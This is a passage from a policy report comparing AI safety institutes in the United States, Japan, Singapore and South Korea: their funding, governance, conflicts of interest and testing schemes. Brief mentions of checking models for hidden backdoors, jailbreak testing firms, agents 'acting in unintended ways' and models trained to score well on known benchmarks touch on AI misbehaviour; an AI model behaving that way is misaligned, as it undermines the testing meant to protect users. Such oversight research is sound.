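Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30.

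Under the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three main steps:

1. Government agencies test a model's hacking abilities using classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
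3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of setting up the process, and gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

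Within two weeks the government had shown that it could also compel companies. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

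In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the latest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the arrangement as a programme called Gold Eagle. By September, the White House was also asking companies to delay British testing of their models.

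The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials cited national security and the need to keep revising it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, accepted that some benchmarks might need to be secret, but told The Daily Signal, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

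### Does this show control or capture?

The events of 2026 seem hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, and OpenAI openly disliked having to seek approval for its customers. Competition Policy International's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the technology industry had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken by the change. Some people in the industry even missed Biden's style of regulation.

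The industry has had more success in shaping the general rules. The review window shrank from a reported 90 days to 30 after an investor objected, and the order rules out compulsory licences. In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the pact covers six developers and that Jay Clayton, the official implementing it, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's contradictory impulses and its "susceptibility to outside interests" undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

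The White House has had considerable control over particular releases, while companies and investors have kept the formal rules light. These can reinforce each other. Without clear law, a developer needs the goodwill of whoever decides on its next release, so it has reason to offer the government political support or good terms. The White House also has an economic reason to approve releases, because delays could cost American companies sales and help their Chinese rivals.

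Control over companies also does little to make CAISI independent, because an institute can be free of Anthropic's influence and still have to follow Cairncross's instructions about what to publish. On the available evidence, political control has been the more serious problem in the United States. The White House stopped CAISI's reports, took a growing part in managing it, and gave other agencies the leading role in a new testing process. There is no comparable evidence that a developer has suppressed any of CAISI's findings.

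Capture would be harder to detect under this arrangement than under Britain's. If the White House approved a risky model because its maker had promised to build data centres or help with exports, the public would see only the approval. CAISI might have warned against it in its report, but people outside the government and the company might not know.

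## Japan: a safety institute inside an industry promotion agency

Japan has no AI developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, and its government worries about how little Japanese people and companies use AI. Japan's safety institute mostly helps businesses use the technology safely. It is housed in an agency that promotes information technology.

### The host agency

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for an AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The Digital Agency, which modernises government computing, began overseeing IPA jointly with METI in April 2025.

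In its 2026 brochure, IPA says it has supported the development of Japanese computing for more than half a century. It now also works on cybersecurity, skills, data and technical standards. In August 2025 it took on equity investment and debt guarantees for chips and AI, according to May 2026 slides by an IPA executive. The agency has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, which it says describes its role more clearly.

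IPA can invest in AI companies, and it also houses the institute that is supposed to examine AI. This would become a serious conflict of interest if IPA invested in a developer whose model the institute then had to test.

IPA shares control of the institute with other government bodies. A council led by Japan's Cabinet Office sets the institute's policy, and 12 ministries and agencies take part, including those for defence, health and the police, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Five public research and technology bodies, including IPA, partner with the institute.

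The involvement of so many ministries makes it harder for any one minister to distort the institute's work, but also harder to get anything done. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) calls itself a "virtual organization" and says that its many layers of governance prevent quick responses. Its partners also follow different rules for handling information, which would probably worry a developer considering whether to send the institute a secret model.

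The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. An insurer mostly buys AI, so this is a milder conflict than Ian Hogarth's stake in Anthropic, which he sold. Still, a serving executive of a large company runs a public body that the government describes as a neutral third party.

### Guides, tools and standards

The institute's best-known publications are two guides for companies. One lists what to check when evaluating an AI system. The other explains red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and includes detailed procedures and a report from a trial on a prototype.

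In September 2025 the institute released a free testing tool based on the guides, along with its source code and data. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) mentions harm to users and society alongside "reputational risks" to developers and providers.

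More than 30 organisations take part in the institute's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). Its staff help write international AI standards and their Japanese versions. They are also studying how to certify AI products, with the stated goal of "formulating a winning scenario for Japan". In March 2026 they published a handbook for companies' chief AI officers on both reducing risk and "maximizing ROI" (return on investment).

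Much of this work is useful, though advice on returns is an odd thing to get from a safety institute. A Japanese hospital that builds a service on an American model can't change the model, but it can check whether the service gives dangerous answers in Japanese. Tests done in London or Washington may not cover that. The weakness is that the company decides whether to run the tests and what to do about the results.

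### Does it test unreleased models?

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI safety institute, said that as of April 2026 the institute lacked the staff and money to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, unlike its counterparts in other leading countries. It therefore only produced guides for companies, and did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions.

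The same officials revealed that NEC and other contractors had built an automatic testing tool that the institute published under its own name. NEC is a Japanese technology company that sells language models, so it helped build a tool that might one day test its own products. Publishing the source code reduces this problem because outsiders can see whether the questions are too easy.

METI, the ministry responsible for the institute, reached a similar conclusion in its January plan for expanding it, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The plan said that weak staffing and budget had left the institute's safety and security functions inadequate.

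The Cabinet Office's plan would change this in stages. The institute would build a testing environment in the fiscal year that began in April 2026. By fiscal 2028 it would be running evaluations, including tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. It would test new products from companies that had signed a memorandum of cooperation with it, so companies would still choose whether to give it access.

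In December 2025, the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers worldwide commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before launch. This would give the institute work it badly wants, but it could also make the developers its clients.

### A law without fines

Parliament passed Japan's first law specifically on AI on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Its title begins "Act on Promotion of Research and Development", which describes its contents fairly well. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, it sets out policies and principles instead of detailed prohibitions like those in the EU's AI Act, and has no monetary penalties.

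Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI measures. Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice isn't fined under this law, though it may be breaking another one, such as copyright or privacy law. The Act doesn't require developers to let anyone test a model before release.

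The institute is due to give technical help with Article 16 investigations. The Cabinet Office's examples include deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property, and biased systems that lead to discrimination in education or hiring. The institute's advice could therefore start to matter to companies, but officials elsewhere in government would decide what to do with it.

The government can put more pressure on companies as a customer. It has made its own generative AI platform, Gennai, available to 180,000 public employees. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* predicts that the platform will set informal standards for security and record-keeping that other suppliers to ministries will have to meet. A company that wants government contracts would then have a commercial reason to follow guidance that is not legally binding.

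### The most AI-friendly country

The law also requires a national AI plan. The cabinet approved the first in December 2025 and the second in July 2026. The June draft of the second, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), repeats the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It presents AI as an answer to a shrinking population, weak investment at home and stagnant wages.

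Japan has a lot of catching up to do. 齊藤 (2026), in *AISIへの期待*, a Cabinet Office presentation to one of the institute's working groups, gives survey results for 2024:

| | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | 27% | 60% | 70% | 81% |
| Companies that use it at work | 55% | 90% | 91% | 96% |

Japan's figure for individuals had tripled from 9% a year earlier. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109.08 billion in the United States.

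These figures help explain why Japanese officials, like British ministers, hope that greater trust will lead more people to use AI. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* quotes a draft of the first plan: "It is crucial to dispel the public's concerns." The government can do that by fixing the problems people worry about or, at less expense, by persuading them not to worry.

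The Cabinet Office has drafted a statement of purpose for the institute. Under the draft, the institute would have the knowledge and technology needed to provide "trustworthy AI" and would make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. It would have three missions: to spread good AI products and services, to speed up innovation and make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and to prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security.

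This goes further than in Britain, where ministers hope testing will lead to growth but gave the institute itself a mission about risk. In Japan, growth would be part of the tester's own job. If its staff found a serious fault in a popular model, publishing the finding would serve the third mission but hinder the first, at least for a while.

Ministers are also changing rules to make AI easier to develop and use. In the draft of the first plan, the government promised a bill to let organisations collect personal information without consent for statistical purposes, which would help with training models. In July 2026 the government decided to set up a council to "drastically overhaul" the legal frameworks for developing and using AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026).

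### Anthropic's agreement and the search for investment

Foreign technology companies announced large investments in Japan shortly before and after the institute opened. In January 2024 Amazon's cloud business announced an investment of ¥2.26 trillion by 2027. In April Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years for cloud computing and AI, and OpenAI opened a Tokyo office, its first in Asia. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Amazon made its promise before the institute existed and Japan is a rich country with many potential cloud customers.

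The connection with Anthropic is closer. On 29 October 2025, the month the company opened its Tokyo office, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. Murakami joined the meeting, and Anthropic and the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation the same day. According to the summary in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, the Cabinet Office's response to the governing party's proposals, Takaichi thanked Anthropic for working with the institute on safety, helping with the use of AI in government and supporting start-ups. She then said she hoped for further investment, such as a development centre in Japan.

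The memorandum covers sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing where the technology is going. The main contents listed by the Cabinet Office do not include access to unreleased models or a promise of investment.

The institute's director was in the room when the prime minister asked Anthropic, a company the institute may later test, for more investment, so she would have known the government's priorities without being told. Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic offered money in return for lenient treatment, and the institute had little leniency to offer because it wasn't evaluating models.

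Japan also has reasons to be strict with foreign developers. The first AI plan aimed to reduce the country's digital trade deficit, according to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). The second seeks to avoid relying too heavily on particular countries or suppliers, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). A critical report on an American model could help Japanese competitors.

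A Japanese model may therefore be the harder test of the institute's independence. In a single set of instructions in December 2025, Takaichi told Ryosei Akazawa, then the METI minister, to help build up the institute and to work with companies on a trustworthy home-grown foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) for robots and other machines. If the institute found that this model was easy to misuse, it would be criticising a flagship project of the ministry that oversees its host.

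### From 30 people to 200

The institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time or on loan from partner bodies. The plans to enlarge it are ambitious:

| Stage | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 30 | ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget |
| Fiscal 2026 | 60 | ¥8.8 billion from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget |
| By fiscal 2028 | 100 | Not settled in April 2026 |
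| Prime minister's target | 200, to match Britain | Not settled in April 2026 |

The new money is about 23 times the earlier sum. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of ¥200 to the pound, it comes to £44 million, or two-thirds of UK AISI's annual funding. It also has to fund work other than testing models, including safety research on robots that work alongside people. Takaichi said the same round of economic measures contained more than ¥400 billion for AI, so the institute's share was about 2%.

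A supplementary budget is a poor basis for hiring because it may not be repeated. The money also reached the institute indirectly, from the Cabinet Office through METI to IPA. The governing party wants the Cabinet Office to jointly oversee the institute's work and share the cost of a regular grant with METI. That would make the institute less dependent on the industry ministry, but it requires a change in the law.

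The institute may find it harder to get staff than money. It says that limits on civil servants' pay make it difficult to recruit in a field where experts are scarce, and officials are working on a more generous pay scale. They have also asked ministries to lend 13 people for a year or two each. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as healthcare and finance, and three on security. People on loan are less likely than recruits from industry to have friends at the AI companies. But they will return to departments that want AI adopted, and many will leave just as they have learned the job.

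### Whose job is it to say no?

Officials have a reasonable case for concentrating on guidance. Most Japanese organisations will use models that someone else built, so problems will often come from how a bank or a factory uses a model. Britain and the United States already test the leading models, and a team of 30 could add little by repeating their work. The Cabinet Office describes a "Japan model" in which government and industry create benchmarks together and companies use them to assess themselves. The government would also be able to evaluate AI itself, and the institute would help to draft rules, binding or not, where needed.

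No public body in this arrangement is responsible for stopping a product, even if the developer's own assessment missed something dangerous. METI and IPA promote the industry, the institute advises, and the AI law gives the government no power to fine a company or stop a release. Relying on British and American testing is risky too, as Britain's loss of access in September 2026 showed.

The government has become less comfortable relying on guidance alone. The cabinet adopted the second plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), on 14 July, about seven months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the quick revision to rapid advances such as Anthropic's Mythos. The new plan calls for the institute to become much more capable by working with foreign governments and AI developers. Such cooperation is probably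 its only practical way to get access to frontier models, though it would leave the institute as reliant on the companies' goodwill as Britain's institute is.

Certification is the closest the current plans come to a power to reject AI products. Officials want an independent certification scheme in place by fiscal 2028, with the institute supplying technical knowledge. Certificates are worthless unless the certifier can refuse them, but the Cabinet Office's draft does not name the body that would make that decision. Under the draft, the institute would also give "relevant parties" technical information to keep high-risk products off the market, but the draft does not specify who would act on it.

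## Singapore: testing as a service to business

Like Japan, Singapore mostly helps companies check how they use AI, but it has gone further in turning testing into an industry. The government writes guides, gives away software, accredits private testing firms and introduces companies to them. It leaves most of the testing to those firms.

### A university centre and a government agency

Two bodies share the work of Singapore's safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the research and technical testing. The Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets policy and deals with other countries' institutes.

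Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is older than any AI safety institute. In June 2022, IMDA and the National Research Foundation announced that they would put S$50 million into a centre for "trust technologies", such as tools for protecting privacy, and use it to build up local talent and businesses. The Economic Development Board (EDB), the investment agency that Matt Clifford held up as a model for Britain, published the announcement as *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. IMDA made the centre the national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

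The Singapore AI Safety Institute inherited commercial aims from the Digital Trust Centre. The centre still lists growing "Singapore's trust technology industry" among its purposes, and its grants are meant to give companies a competitive edge through new intellectual property. The institute says its own objectives match the centre's, which include strengthening the country's position as a "trusted hub in the digital economy".

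Singapore's institute focuses its tests on AI agents and on how AI works in different languages and cultures. It worked with South Korea's institute to study whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's to check whether a model that grades other models' answers is consistent across languages. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. Like Japan's guides, much of this work covers problems that British and American tests may miss.

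The institute's description of its work doesn't mention testing models before release, but the Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model.

The S$50 million grant (about US$37 million) covers five years from October 2022. That is roughly US$7.4 million a year for all the centre's work, including privacy and digital identity, so the institute probably has less to spend on AI than its American counterpart. The institute's website lists no other funding.

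### IMDA's two jobs

Parliament created IMDA in 2016 by merging two older agencies. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes it as "the single regulator and developer" for telecommunications and media, in MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Draft Info-Communications Media Development Authority (Amendment) Bill* (2025). Section 5(1) of its founding law sets out its duties, which Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* quotes. They include duties to:

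- "promote the efficiency, competitiveness (including internationally) and development" of the country's information, communications and media industry;
- "regulate the provision and use" of telecommunication systems and media services;
- promote the use of information and communications technology;
- "promote, where suitable, self-regulation";
- "represent Singapore and advance Singapore's interest internationally".

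Britain created a dual mandate by putting its institute in a department that also wanted growth, whereas Singapore wrote one into the law governing a single agency. The minister can give that agency directions. In December 2025 the ministry proposed changes to the law, but they concern competition between media companies and would leave both parts of the mandate with the agency.

An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry may write rules that companies can follow, because it works closely with them. IMDA also has authority in its older fields, where it can, for example, block some mergers and issue directions to telecommunications companies.

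In its AI work, IMDA has relied on guidance, free software and introductions, all of which companies can use or ignore. The usual worry about a dual mandate, that promotion will weaken enforcement, has limited relevance because Singapore has had little AI enforcement.

### AI Verify and the companies behind it

AI Verify is a free toolkit for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched an early version in May 2022 and released the code a year later. It combines software tests with a checklist covering 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the companies consulted on the toolkit's design.

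The original software tested older kinds of AI, such as a system that scores loan applications. A second tool, Project Moonshot, followed in May 2024 for applications built on language models. It supports red-teaming and also runs applications through sets of test questions. One question is whether nasi lemak, a Malay coconut rice dish, is an Indian dish served with braised chicken.

IMDA set up the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to run these tools, and the foundation describes itself as IMDA's wholly owned subsidiary. Companies can join as general or premier members. The nine premier members are AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce and IMDA itself.

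Premier members get a seat on the governing committee. Under AI Verify Foundation's *Membership Charter*, the committee advises on strategy and sets the direction of the foundation's product plans. Each premier member has one vote, so IMDA has one of nine, while IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have two between them. Six representatives make a quorum and a majority decides, so four companies could carry a vote. Six companies could amend the charter without IMDA's agreement. Meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise.

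According to the charter, members have no rights under company law, and IMDA owns the foundation outright, so it could presumably change the arrangement if it disliked the committee's direction. Ordinarily, though, companies that sell AI have a strong say in how Singapore's public testing tools develop, and outsiders can't see how they use that influence.

General members have no vote, but their statements in AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* suggest other reasons for joining. Adobe welcomed the chance to share ideas with government bodies such as IMDA. Amdocs, a software company, planned to build the AI Verify toolkit into the services it sells. Several other members are testing firms, which gain contacts and credibility from the foundation.

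### The 2025 assurance pilot

The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They argued that most testing covered the underlying general-purpose models, while many failures would come from the applications that companies build on them. A hospital's AI assistant might run on a well-tested model and still give a dangerous answer because it looked up the wrong patient record.

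The organisers paired specialist testing firms with companies that had built or deployed an application. The application had to be in use or close to it, and the company couldn't test its own work. Testing ran through March and April, and the organisers presented the findings in May.

Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part, from Singapore and eight other places. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for companies' own staff and five for outside users. In most cases a person checked or supervised the output. The most common uses included summarising text and answering questions from a company's own documents.

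Deciding what to test was hard. Most deployers cared about accuracy, compliance with industry rules, and offensive or harmful content. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public applications. They usually had to write test questions for each application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual situations.

Marking the answers was difficult too. Human reviewers were reliable but slow, so many testers used a language model to mark the answers and had people check its marking. The report recommends examining the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. If the hospital's assistant gets something wrong, the tester can see whether it found the wrong record or misread the right one.

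These lessons seem sound. One was mildly inconvenient for the organisers, because testers in the pilot had found ready-made benchmarks the least useful, and Project Moonshot offers such benchmarks.

### Who paid, and what stayed private

Some testing firms worked for free. The rules of the scheme that replaced the pilot refer to testers who had already done a test "for free in the pilot or sandbox", but don't give a number. In return, testers got a real application to practise on, publicity and a possible customer.

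Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) distinguishes checks by firms under contract to an AI company from checks by independent organisations such as universities and campaign groups. Singapore's pilot relied on specialist firms. A firm that offers a client its first test free in the hope of selling a second has a reason to keep the client happy. This incentive can produce the drift towards leniency that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

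The foundation published the general findings and 17 case studies, but the public learned more about how companies had tested than about how badly any application had done. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. Its rules, set out in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), require participants to publish "limited details (not actual test results)". The document gives the pilot's case studies as examples, which suggests that they also left out the results.

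Under the sandbox rules:

- only the deployer and the tester see the results, unless one of them asks to share them and the regulator agrees;
- other regulators may observe, but a company that doesn't want them there can avoid them;
- nobody certifies or approves the application at the end;
- IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for guidance and introductions, while the testing firm may charge the deployer.

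Singapore's government does not normally receive the test results, and the company being tested decides whether to share them. A minister there would therefore have no report to soften, whereas a minister in London might press UK AISI to soften a report about an investor.

The organisers can fairly argue that few companies would volunteer an application for testing if a bad result might be published, and that an application tested in private is safer than one not tested at all. The lack of a certificate also stops companies from claiming that they passed. But participants can appear on the foundation's website and at its events, so they can advertise that they took part without revealing what the tester found.

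### Accrediting the testers

Singapore then began accrediting testing firms so that buyers could tell which were competent. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the programme in May 2026, and the foundation launched it in October with a first group of accredited firms. British officials had judged their own market too immature for accreditation.

An applicant for accreditation must show that it can do the tests it sells, that its finances are sound and that it has enough staff. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also requires a good track record "with a commitment of business activity in Singapore". That commitment is unrelated to skill, so a first-rate foreign laboratory with no plans for business in Singapore would apparently not qualify. Accreditation is therefore a way to attract firms as well as a mark of quality. The planned subsidies for sandbox testing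 work similarly, since doing the tests in Singapore will count towards eligibility.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns that accrediting a firm doesn't guarantee the safety of any system the firm has tested.

The foundation may find it awkward to judge its own members. The published criteria don't stop members from applying, and Resaro, which has a vote on the governing committee, is itself a testing company. The charter doesn't give the committee any say over individual applications, but the committee guides the organisation that assesses them. The foundation could easily publish a rule on who must step aside.

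### Trust as a reason to come to Singapore

Singapore's government wants the country to profit from AI mainly by using it. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the country aims to excel at turning AI capabilities into economic and social value (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A programme that builds on the national AI strategy aims to help 10,000 local businesses adopt AI over three years (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026, *National AI Impact Programme launched to strengthen Singapore's AI capabilities*).

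In this plan, testing is meant to give businesses confidence. Teo has compared AI with civil aviation, where layers of safeguards and standards make people willing to fly (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison is a good one, but it also shows how far Singapore has to go, because airlines can't choose to keep the regulator away from a safety test.

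EDB, which exists to attract foreign investors, has also publicised the pilot's findings in *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* and the accreditation scheme in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). IMDA has mapped its testing framework onto American guidance from NIST, and Teo said this would make it easier for businesses operating in both countries to meet their obligations.

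Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, based on IMDA's toolkit and guides, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If other countries adopt it, firms that learned to test AI in Singapore will have an early advantage.

OpenAI chose Singapore for an office in 2024, Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced one that November. Singapore's testing schemes probably had little influence on these decisions. The country already offered skilled staff, stable government and a base for selling to the rest of Southeast Asia, and none of the schemes requires these companies to submit a frontier model. Trusted testing is more likely to attract testing firms, because it brings them customers.

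Access to chips may matter more to the larger companies. In November 2026 the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements for sales of advanced chips to Singapore. Teo promised that legitimate businesses would keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026).

### Neutral host or convenient tester?

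Singapore's supporters see its small size as an advantage. It has no major AI developer like OpenAI or DeepSeek to protect, and it has good relations with both the United States and China. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the resulting report, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It also argues that rival companies and countries have good reason to share some of this work. Few other governments could have brought together its contributors, who included American and Chinese scientists and people from leading AI companies.

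In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries needed common rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

Singapore does have some stake in the technology. TechNode Global reported that IMDA supports MERaLiON, a language model that another state agency developed for Southeast Asian languages. Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek, was a founding premier member of the foundation. These interests are small compared with those of Washington or Beijing, but IMDA would be in a difficult position if its own institute found that MERaLiON was unsafe in Malay or Tamil.

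Sceptics worry more about companies than about countries. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, report criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute that developers can train models to do well on known benchmarks, and that tests can be chosen to make a model look good. Singapore's schemes are especially open to the second problem because the deployer decides which risks matter and agrees with the tester on what counts as a good result. A bank, for example, may care more about wrong answers that expose it to a lawsuit than about a chatbot that is slightly ruder to customers who write in Singlish.

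The sandbox's scope also suits some of the foundation's most powerful members. It covers applications but excludes the underlying models, which Google, Microsoft and AWS sell. There is a sensible reason to exclude models, since other institutes already test them. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute have also warned that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, which supports testing applications, as Singapore does. Nothing suggests that the companies asked for the exclusion, but they have no reason to object to it.

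IMDA's list of risks has grown, which counts against the sceptics. In July 2025 the sandbox's main list had four: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaked data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. IMDA's testing guide now also includes biased decisions, while Britain's institute has dropped bias from its remit. In October 2026 IMDA added a guide for AI agents after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. According to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it can access and the decisions it makes.

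Singapore is a good neutral host for scientists and diplomats who need somewhere to agree on methods. That doesn't make it an independent judge of companies, and so far it has hardly tried to be one. Its approach serves customers and patients least well, because they bear the consequences of a failed test but have no right to hear about it.

In October 2026 the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). If those safeguards become compulsory, a regulator will probably need to see the test results that companies can now keep private, and IMDA would have to enforce rules on some of the companies that help steer its foundation.

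## South Korea: a safety institute in a drive to become a top-three AI power

South Korea's government wants the country to rank third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China. Like the US government, it favours domestic developers, but it also gives them computing power, ranks their models and decides which teams keep its support. The country's safety institute tests those models and answers to the ministry that funds their development.

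### An institute inside a state laboratory

The government promised a safety institute at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and opened it on 27 November that year. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory under the science ministry. Its offices are in Seongnam, the city south of Seoul that contains the Pangyo technology district.

At the launch, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium to work with the institute. They included Naver, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, all of which later competed for state support for their models. The new institute needed their expertise, and in return they got an early say in how it would test them.

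The director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the opening that the institute would help Korean companies compete abroad by reducing the risks that held them back, and that it would not be a regulator. Two years later, he described much the same role in an interview with ZDNet Korea (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He said the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute doesn't approve or halt releases itself.

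Kim also said Korean testing should not put an extra burden on companies. He wants other countries to accept the institute's results, so that a company doesn't have to repeat similar tests in each market. He has asked the government for a sealed testing facility that Korean companies could share, and he wants private firms to do much of the specialised testing, with the institute helping them reach a world standard. These services would be useful, but the companies the institute tests would also be its clients.

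The institute's evaluation office had only seven people, according to staffing figures that Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, obtained in September 2026 (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). One of them worked on law and standards. The other six test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether their safeguards hold. They have five servers with AI chips, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was too little to test the very largest models properly.

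The institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, about 7% of UK AISI's according to the same figures. Lee argued that the institute's place inside ETRI makes it harder to hire experts and to evaluate models independently. He wants parliament to give it legal independence, its own budget and control over its appointments.

Another Democratic Party member, Lee Ju-hee, compared the science ministry's planned 2027 spending on building AI with its planned spending on AI safety. The ministry has set aside 6.149 trillion won for models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024, and one project to buy AI servers will cost 140 times the safety budget.

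The ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because chips cost far more than testers. Safety spending is also due to rise by 36%. But spending on performance and infrastructure is due to rise by 116%, so the testers will have more and larger models to examine without a matching increase in resources.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its full title covers both developing AI and creating a foundation for trust. The science minister is responsible for both, promoting the industry and investigating companies that may have broken the rules.

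Under the Act, the minister "may" operate a safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and working with other countries. This gives the institute a firmer legal basis than UK AISI, whose remit a British minister could change with a press release, but it doesn't make the institute independent of the Korean minister.

The Act's safety duties for large models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the minister.

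A common rule of thumb shows how high that threshold is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × tokens of training data.

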